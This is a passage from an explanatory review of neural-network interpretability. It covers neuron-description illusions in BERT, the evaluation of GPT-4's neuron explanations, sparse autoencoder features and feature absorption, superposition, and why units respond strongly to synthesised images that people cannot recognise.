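Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. They gave the model 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that most activated it.

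In the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those asking what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had searched only Quora could reasonably have called it a song neuron.

Two people then looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences activated anything strongly.

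| Ten sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Most active for a random mixture of neurons | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% |

The second row is the most worrying because people found patterns for random mixtures about as often as for neurons. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore not evidence that a neuron has a special role. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, but this average is based on few neurons because the published results cover only 25 sets of neuron sentences.

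Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten sentences for almost any combination of neurons tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also covers only a narrow range of English. The readers contributed too, and they differed in how many patterns they found. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another found 23 in 40 sets.

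In any single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested showed a steady relationship, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady relationship in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to a particular next word may not produce the illusion, especially when researchers search several types of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one type of text.

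*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) also applied activation maximisation to a text model, optimising inputs for single BERT neurons and comparing them with BERT's internal codes for real words. The optimised inputs generally could not be expressed in words. They resemble the unrecognisable images, except that they need not correspond to any text a person could type.

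### Testing GPT-4's descriptions for both kinds of error

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the five that activated each neuron most. To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

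Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the best descriptions. They drew these at random from the 1,700 or so with a score of at least 0.8, which is the top 0.6%. The test worked as follows:

1. To find missed cases, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence.
2. To find wrong firings, the researchers searched a large text collection for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each one fitted the description.
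3. The researchers checked the sentences by hand. They found over 95% valid and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.
4. They counted the neuron as firing if its activation on any token of the word or phrase was above zero.

The neurons fired on 64% of the cases that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of their firings fitted. This gives an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall.) Here are some of the errors:

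| Description | Fired correctly | Missed | Fired wrongly in a sentence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | revamping a website |
| Colour-related words | violet, pink | magenta | opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | themselves | herself | a doorknob |

The descriptions clearly contain some information, since random pairings did much worse. But even among the best descriptions, about a third of the expected firings never happened. The 50% figure is harder to interpret. It depends on how many sentences of each kind the researchers included, so it doesn't measure the neurons' precision on ordinary text.

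A description can make all these errors and still have a high GPT-4 score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". The score can reflect the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.05%. Oikarinen and colleagues later found this weakness more generally in scores that mix top and random inputs. Within the sample of 300, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, but a strong correlation was harder to find because all these neurons had high scores.

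Some descriptions are also too vague to test precisely. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether a question mark should count. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Two careful people could therefore interpret a description differently and give the same neuron different error rates, even if they agree about what each text contains.

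When Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 16 neurons with similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73. It reached 0.69 with 16 random neurons, so choosing the 16 by their descriptions added little.

They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output. Suppose GPT-2 XL is given "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replace the activations of some "year" neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons represent the year, the model should continue with 2001. In most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words worked much better, so the descriptions were partly to blame. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

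### Sparse autoencoder features

Much of the later work replaces neurons with sparse autoencoder features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. If x is the list of activations in the layer for one token, feature i has the activation

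fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The autoencoder then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so most features are exactly zero on most tokens. In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Zero is therefore a natural threshold for counting a feature as active, whereas neurons often have no natural threshold.

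To measure how often a feature's firings fit its description, Templeton and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 firings per feature, from 0 for a completely irrelevant description to 3 for one that cleanly identifies the text. They also checked some examples by hand but do not report how often they agreed with the ratings.

They plotted the ratings against activation for four features chosen because their meanings seemed simple. The strongest activations nearly always fitted the feature's meaning. One feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included references to other bridges and tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

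A band-by-band plot like this does not give the feature's overall precision. Suppose the strongest band is always right but contains only 1% of the firings, and the rest are right 30% of the time. Overall precision is then just under 31%. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum critique, therefore asks for the share of firings in each band. Templeton and colleagues had in effect already answered that the largest activations matter most to the model's behaviour and that very weak ones may mean little. That supports using a higher threshold, but the feature's name then applies only to activations above it.

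Testing a feature on text near the edge of its description can be more informative than rating the text that typically makes it fire. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on attempts to divide by zero. The description "typing mistakes" would therefore have been too broad in one way and too narrow in another, so the researchers chose "errors in code". They did not establish that the feature fires on every kind of code error.

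### Detection scoring

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the judge's task closer to a forced choice. One language model is given 40 short texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. In the task called detection, a second model, the judge, is given only the description and some new texts, and must say which texts activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge must decide whether those tokens activated the feature.

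The main tests used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, with ten activating texts from each tenth of the activation distribution. When the first model was given only the strongest examples, its descriptions were concise and good at ruling out non-activating texts, but they missed many texts that activated the feature more weakly. Using examples from the whole distribution produced broader descriptions that were sometimes too vague. Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the choice of text collection. In these tests, it also depended on the activation level of the examples.

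A test in which half the texts activate the feature makes the agreement look better than it would be on ordinary text, where the features fire on fewer than 0.01% of texts. On ordinary text, even a judge that rarely errs could produce far more false alarms than correct "yes" answers, as with the mistaken lighthouse labels.

Random non-activating texts are also easy to rule out. If a feature fires only on mentions of Wednesday but its description is "days of the week", 100 random texts might contain too few mentions of other days to show that the description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs work.

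### How well do the judges match people?

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 texts, on a four-step scale much like the one Claude had used. They then compared each feature's average human rating with its automated scores from detection, fuzzing, simulation (OpenAI's method of predicting activations) and two measures that need less compute.

| Automated score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
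|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 is high enough to compare large groups of features, but too low to replace a human check on any one of them. It measures agreement about which features have good descriptions, not how often a judge and a person agree about a single text. Human raters score whether the description fits the activation, so the scale seems to cover wrong firings better than missed cases.

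Llama 3.1 70b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores when used as judges. This suggests the scores are consistent across judges, though the two models could make the same mistakes.

### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

Rating the texts on which a feature fires does not show how often it fails to fire on texts about the same concept. Templeton and colleagues say they struggled to measure these misses rigorously, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

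Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had the language model GPT-4.1-mini read 15 texts that activated a feature and write 10 similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. This is a true positive rate in which the positives are texts meant to resemble the originals, rather than texts that fit a description.

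They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, luck could explain some of the 82. A feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 lowest scores are probably not due to luck.

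To check whether the new texts matched the originals, annotators compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. This is direct evidence that people can see a concept when the unit does not fire, the reverse of the case in this report's title.

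The averages probably make the features look more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when the original texts were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of features in the million-feature autoencoders. The new texts also closely resembled known examples. In early trials, adding an automated description to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Someone relying on the description alone should therefore expect more cases where the feature doesn't fire.

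Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. It fell with size in all seven designs tested. Yet Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoders with more features had better description scores. Splitting a model's activations into more features may make each feature easier to describe but less likely to fire on all the text that fits its description.

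### Feature absorption

The training objective is one cause of missed cases. Suppose a text about India adds two perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the model's activations, one for "Asia" and one for "India". If a separate feature represents each vector, the activity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Training can instead point the India feature along the sum of the two vectors, which has length √2, and leave the Asia feature at zero for this text. The reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty falls to about 1.41. The Asia feature still fires for Japan, so a person looking at its top examples may not notice that it doesn't fire for India.

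*A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption. In small artificial examples, it also found partial absorption, where the general feature still fires, but weakly. Raising the threshold to remove false positives would turn these weak firings into misses. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, illustrates absorption with a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of words beginning with S and fails on the rest for no apparent reason.

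First letters are useful for testing because the right answer is always known. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a method in which researchers train a simple classifier to read the first letter from the model's activations, and then identify the features that track it best. They look for words where those features fail but the classifier succeeds, and check whether another feature supplies the missing information. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It counts absorption as full only if the main features are practically zero and one other feature accounts for at least 40% of the signal.

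Absorption counts as a false negative for the feature, but the network still represents the concept through a different feature. A monitor that relies on a single feature, for example to detect harmful requests, could therefore fail to flag a kind of request that has its own feature.

### Features against neurons and random baselines

Descriptions fit features better than they fit single neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write the descriptions and predict activations from them. The features scored significantly higher on average. The features' activations also matched their descriptions more closely than did the activations of neurons in the previous layer. Paulo and colleagues also found higher scores for features, even after they made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones on each token.

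A language model was the judge in all of these comparisons. Most of the evidence also comes from texts on which the units fired or from random texts, which rarely include borderline cases for a description. Tian and colleagues did not run their sensitivity test on neurons, so it does not show whether features miss fewer cases than neurons do.

A larger gap is the lack of a random baseline for detection. Paulo and colleagues compared a trained autoencoder with one whose weights were random, but only on how predictably each feature changed the model's output. The trained features did better, but they might not also do better at detection. Bolukbasi and colleagues' result for random mixtures of BERT neurons is a good reason to check.

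### Neurons chosen by average precision

Researchers can also start from a concept and search for the neurons that detect it. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ExpertLens. For each concept, such as "cat", the researchers used a language model to generate 400 sentences containing it and took another 1,000 sentences from other concepts. They scored each neuron on how well it separated the two sets, using average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve), and called it an expert if its score passed a threshold.

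The lowest threshold, 0.5, is modest. Since 400 of the 1,400 sentences contain the concept, a neuron that responds at random would have an average precision of about 0.29. An expert's average precision could be far lower on ordinary text, where cats are mentioned much less often.

The researchers then measured how similar two concepts are to the model by the overlap between their sets of experts, calculated the same way as IoU. They compared these measurements with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. In three Pythia models, the rank correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79, in order of model size. People's agreement with one another was 0.84. Measuring similarity from the model's internal codes for single words instead gave correlations of at most 0.25.

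This agreement is impressive, but it concerns the relationships between concepts. Nobody judged whether a sentence was about a cat, so the study does not measure how often people and a neuron agree on a text. Its success depends on neurons responding to more than one concept. In the largest model, 42% of the expert neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", compared with at most 8% in the control comparisons. That overlap reflects how people group animals, but a neuron that responds to all four would produce many false positives as a cat detector.

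## Why a unit can fire strongly when people recognise nothing

There are six main explanations for why a unit fires strongly on an image in which people see nothing they can name, and several may apply to the same unit. The unit may respond to a feature that usually accompanies a concept rather than to the concept itself, or it may respond to several concepts. The image may be unlike anything in the training data. The activation may be less unusual than it looks. Viewers may see something that they do not report, or the software that drew the image may be unable to draw what the unit responds to.

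### A feature that accompanies the concept

Training only requires a unit to be useful on the training pictures. If nearly every photograph of a cow includes grass, a unit that responds to grass may separate cows from most other things almost as well as a unit that responds to cows. The two units would be hard to tell apart using ordinary photographs. Activation maximisation can go beyond such photographs and produce an image with only the grass feature, in which people see no cow.

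If this explanation is right, the unit's response should depend on the feature, whether or not the concept is present. Face neurons in monkeys behave this way. Bardon and colleagues note that these neurons were already known to respond to clocks and fruit, but there was little evidence that anything except a face could activate them as strongly as a face does. The researchers provided that evidence with their evolved images.

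Artificial networks show similar effects. Görgün and colleagues visualised the units that mattered most for a network's "pineapple" class and found that some respond to groups of fruit. Many of the training photographs show pineapples in such groups.

This explanation works best when people see something related to the concept, such as fur or a round outline. It is less convincing for coloured static, unless the feature is too faint or fine for people to notice.

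### Several concepts in one unit

One possible cause of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent five concepts. It can give each concept a direction in a plane, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The units' activations, before any ReLU, are then the coordinates of these directions:

| Concept in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
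|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Violin | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Zebra | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Kettle | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 2 is polysemantic because it responds to both violins and lemons. The next layer can still detect lighthouses by subtracting 0.31 from unit 1's activation and applying a ReLU. A lighthouse alone then gives 0.69, and any other concept alone gives 0.

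Errors arise when concepts occur together. If a picture contains a violin and a kettle, their effects on unit 2 cancel and their effects on unit 1 add up to 0.62. The lighthouse detector outputs 0.31, although there is no lighthouse. If the violin and the kettle each had 1.62 times their usual effect, the two activations would be exactly those of a lighthouse, and no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

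This rarely matters for ordinary pictures if the concepts are rare. If a violin and a kettle each occur independently in 1% of pictures, they appear together in only one picture in 10,000, but if each occurs in half of all pictures, they appear together in a quarter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition to work: few features are active at once, and the network can tolerate some interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks trained on artificial data, including one with five features and two dimensions, stored extra features in superposition when the features were sparse. But an optimisation procedure can search for the combinations that photographs almost never contain.

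If a unit is polysemantic, people should recognise several different things in the photographs that activate it, rather than nothing. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting polysemantic units, relies on finding different concepts among the image regions that activate a unit most. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. People can recognise either in a photograph, so polysemanticity explains a failure to recognise anything only when a synthesised image blends the two.

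In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) found that the image for one channel in a layer of Stable Diffusion mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur without forming a whole animal. It raised the channel's activation to 14.3, when the normal range is 3 to 5. Sparse autoencoder features from the same layer gave clearer images, including a recognisable human figure. One of these features reached 10.6, when its normal maximum is 3 to 4, and its images were still interpretable. An activation far above the normal range therefore does not by itself make an image meaningless.

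That comparison supports polysemanticity as an explanation, but the evidence is limited. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe only two channels and two features in detail, and they judged the images themselves. Polysemanticity cannot be the whole explanation, because the images for both channels and features became fine noise unless the search started from a suitable picture.

A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. Suppose a layer has two units and only two concepts, but the concepts' directions are at 45 degrees to the units' axes. One unit will then respond equally to both concepts, even though the layer had room to give each its own unit. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting values can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber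 features. The finding in *Local vs distributed representations* that people understand directions better than single neurons therefore supports polysemanticity but does not show what causes it.

### Many small changes that add up

Training penalises a network for mistakes on its training images, but it places little direct constraint on how units respond to images unlike them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why even a very simple unit can respond strongly to such images. Their linear unit is a weighted sum, like the simplified unit described earlier. If every input value changes by ε in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by

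ε × Σ|wᵢ| = ε × m × n

where wᵢ is the weight on input value i, n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. In the earlier example, n was 150,528 and ε and m were both 0.01, which gave an increase of about 15.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If all the weights have size m and each change is randomly +ε or −ε, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in activation is

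ε × m × √n ≈ 0.04

The coordinated pattern is √n (about 388) times as effective. Noise would almost never produce it, but gradient ascent builds it directly.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a model with a single linear unit that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%, but it rose to 99% when they changed every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range in the direction that most harmed accuracy. People could see no connection between the added pattern and 3s or 7s. This is strong evidence that a unit can respond to a pattern people don't recognise, even without superposition or an image generator.

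How far the linear account extends to deep networks is less certain. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that along a line between two inputs, they behave linearly until a ReLU switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where these switches occur and rejected a core assumption of the linear account for several networks. They also found that networks trained with DiffAI, a method for resisting small harmful changes to the input, were more linear than others. If linearity were the main cause of vulnerability to such changes, we would expect these networks to be less linear.

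A weaker version of the account is still tenable. Gradient ascent recalculates the gradient at every step, so many small effects can add up even if the network is not linear over long distances. This also fits the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, since that training penalises responses to small coordinated changes. But metamers can be unrecognisable even though they keep activations at natural levels, so an image can be far from the training data without pushing any unit beyond its usual range.

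### Do synthesised images take the same route as photographs?

If a synthesised image shows what a unit normally responds to, a network should process it much like a photograph of the same thing. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this with GoogLeNet's output units, whose classes are known. They chose 10 classes at random, synthesised 10 images for each, and compared the activations these images produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. If s stands for the average rank correlation between two sets of activations, their score for a layer is

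(s for synthesised and photograph, same class − s for photographs of different classes) / (s for photographs of the same class − s for photographs of different classes)

The score is 1 when a synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. It was around 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The synthesised images therefore activated the right output unit through activations in earlier layers that were largely different from those photographs produce, somewhat as the violin and kettle activated the lighthouse detector.

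Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the difference between synthesised images and photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class resembled one another much more than synthesised images resembled ordinary photographs of their class. Synthesised images may still be unfamiliar in a more extreme way.

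The test covers only output units in one older network, so hidden units might behave differently. An image could also pass the test and still mislead people about what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a network trained only on cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but people would think the unit responds to cows.

### Activation has no fixed scale

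An activation of 30 may be no more significant than an activation of 3. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activations become ten times as large, but the network's output stays the same. An activation is therefore high only relative to something else, such as the unit's activations on a set of photographs.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski give an example in which the comparison matters. Stable Diffusion produces a picture over many steps, and they synthesised images at three of them for the feature that responds to human figures. At two steps, the images showed a person and reached activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At the third, the images were plain and reached only 1.8. The plain images need little explanation, because the feature was not firing strongly compared with its activations at the other two steps.

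An image can also activate one unit strongly but another more strongly. Görgün and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the images that MACO had synthesised for its output units, and the network assigned only 29% of them to the intended class. MACO had raised the output for that class, but for most images the output for another class was higher.

Scale explains only some of the disagreement. A higher threshold removes it for many weak firings, such as those of the central reservation unit. But a higher threshold cannot help when a synthesised image activates a unit more strongly than every available photograph, because any threshold that excludes the image also excludes all the photographs.

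### People see something but do not report it

One of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's features seems to respond to pictures composed along a diagonal from top left to bottom right. The pictures that activate it share no object or texture, so someone asked to name an object they all contain should answer "nothing", even if they notice the diagonal.

Disagreement over words is also weak evidence that people see nothing. In the study by Bardon and colleagues, the most common word made up only 14% of the descriptions of images evolved for face neurons, but it made up only 21% even for photographs of faces, which people can describe with several different words. The figure was 86% for photographs of chairs, which have one obvious name, and 13% for abstract drawings.

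If people recognise something but lack a word for it, they should do better when they can choose from a list. They did choose "face" from a list far more often than they wrote it, but a list also forces people to choose something when they see nothing. Missing vocabulary cannot explain the results for late-stage metamers, because people were close to chance even when they chose from 16 categories.

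### The generator cannot draw it

Some methods, such as *DEXTER*, can show viewers only what an image generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce what a unit responds to most, viewers will see a substitute.

How much this matters depends on whether the unit and the viewer receive the same input. Bardon and colleagues showed monkeys the same pictures as the human participants. The generator may have made faces harder to recognise, though people recognised most of the faces it redrew. Either way, the neurons fired in response to the finished pictures.

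In Stable Diffusion, the units receive a compressed code, and a separate decoder turns that code into the picture that people see. Szokalski and Modrzejewski explain that most values in the code are normally between −3 and 3, and that values outside this range produce pictures that are too colourful and bright. A unit could therefore respond to something in the code that the decoder draws badly. Szokalski and Modrzejewski added penalties to keep the code within its normal range. For one feature, a stronger penalty and more random shifts and rotations during the search turned a muddy texture into a clear cable, which matched the pictures that normally activate the feature. The feature had a clear meaning, but the original settings had made its image unrecognisable.

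### What the strongest input can guarantee

Even a perfect picture of the input that activates a unit most strongly is little help in predicting the unit's responses to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for a unit whose activation f(x) is always between 0 and 1. They assumed that a researcher knows which images activate the unit most and least, knows the two activations, f_max and f_min, and may use any rule to predict the unit's activation on a new image.

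Guessing halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any unit and any rule, another possible unit has the same strongest and weakest images, and the rule's error for that unit is at least this large on some input. A second theorem states that no rule can even be guaranteed to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

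Suppose the input is one number between 0 and 1. Unit A's activation stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Unit B's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Both units have their lowest activation at input 0 and their highest at input 1, but at input 0.5 unit A gives 0 and unit B gives 1. Any single prediction for input 0.5 based on those extremes must therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

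The result holds for neural networks in general, including those that minimise their average error on some data. Knowing that a unit is piecewise linear, or that its activation never falls as the input values rise, does not help the researcher make predictions. The researcher can make exact predictions if the activation is constant or is a linear function of a single input value. Knowing that the activation changes only slowly as the input changes may also help.

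These are worst-case results, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often real units mislead people. They also see no conflict with the finding by Borowski and colleagues that synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit, since a particular viewer can be right about particular units. The argument also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, so it is not a reason to trust photographs alone.

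Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs. They still consider visualisation useful for suggesting what a unit responds to, but not for confirming it, and they recommend combining it with other evidence. Visualisation helped with the diagonal feature, for example, because the synthesised strokes revealed a pattern that was hard to spot in the pictures that normally activate the feature.

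Newer methods also show that some failures of recognition come from how researchers make the images. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to classify images made for ResNet-50's output units. CLIP was right for 67% of images made with VITAL and 13% of those made with MACO, compared with 69% of real photographs. But VITAL imitates the statistics of real images, so its success does not rule out that the units also fire strongly for unrecognisable ones.

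### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation suggests a different control:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanying feature | Use photographs with the feature but not the concept, and the reverse | Activation follows the feature |
| Several concepts | Split the layer into directions and synthesise an image for each | Each image shows one clear thing |
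| Small changes that add up | Shift or rotate the image slightly | Activation collapses |
| No fixed scale | Rank the activation among those for many photographs | It is within the usual range |
| Unreported recognition | Ask people to name the image, then to choose between options | Choices beat chance when naming fails |
| Limits of the generator | Have it redraw photographs of the concept | People cannot recognise those either |

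These results may still leave it unclear whether the neuron that responds to donuts and carrots represents two concepts or one feature they share, such as an orange colour. Grey photographs of both would test whether the neuron is responding to colour, but a researcher can always propose another shared feature. As tests rule out more of these features, it becomes more plausible that the neuron is polysemantic.

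Superposition and the adding up of small changes are harder to separate. In the violin example, the unwanted activation is a sum over concepts, while in the linear example it is a sum over pixels. Both descriptions could fit the same image, because a deep unit receives its input from earlier units. Static might weakly activate hundreds of earlier features, whose interference adds up to a strong response. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which suggests that superposition and the adding up of small changes may not be fully separate causes. A direct test would compare equally accurate networks with different amounts of superposition and ask people what they see in the images synthesised for each. None of the studies described here did this.
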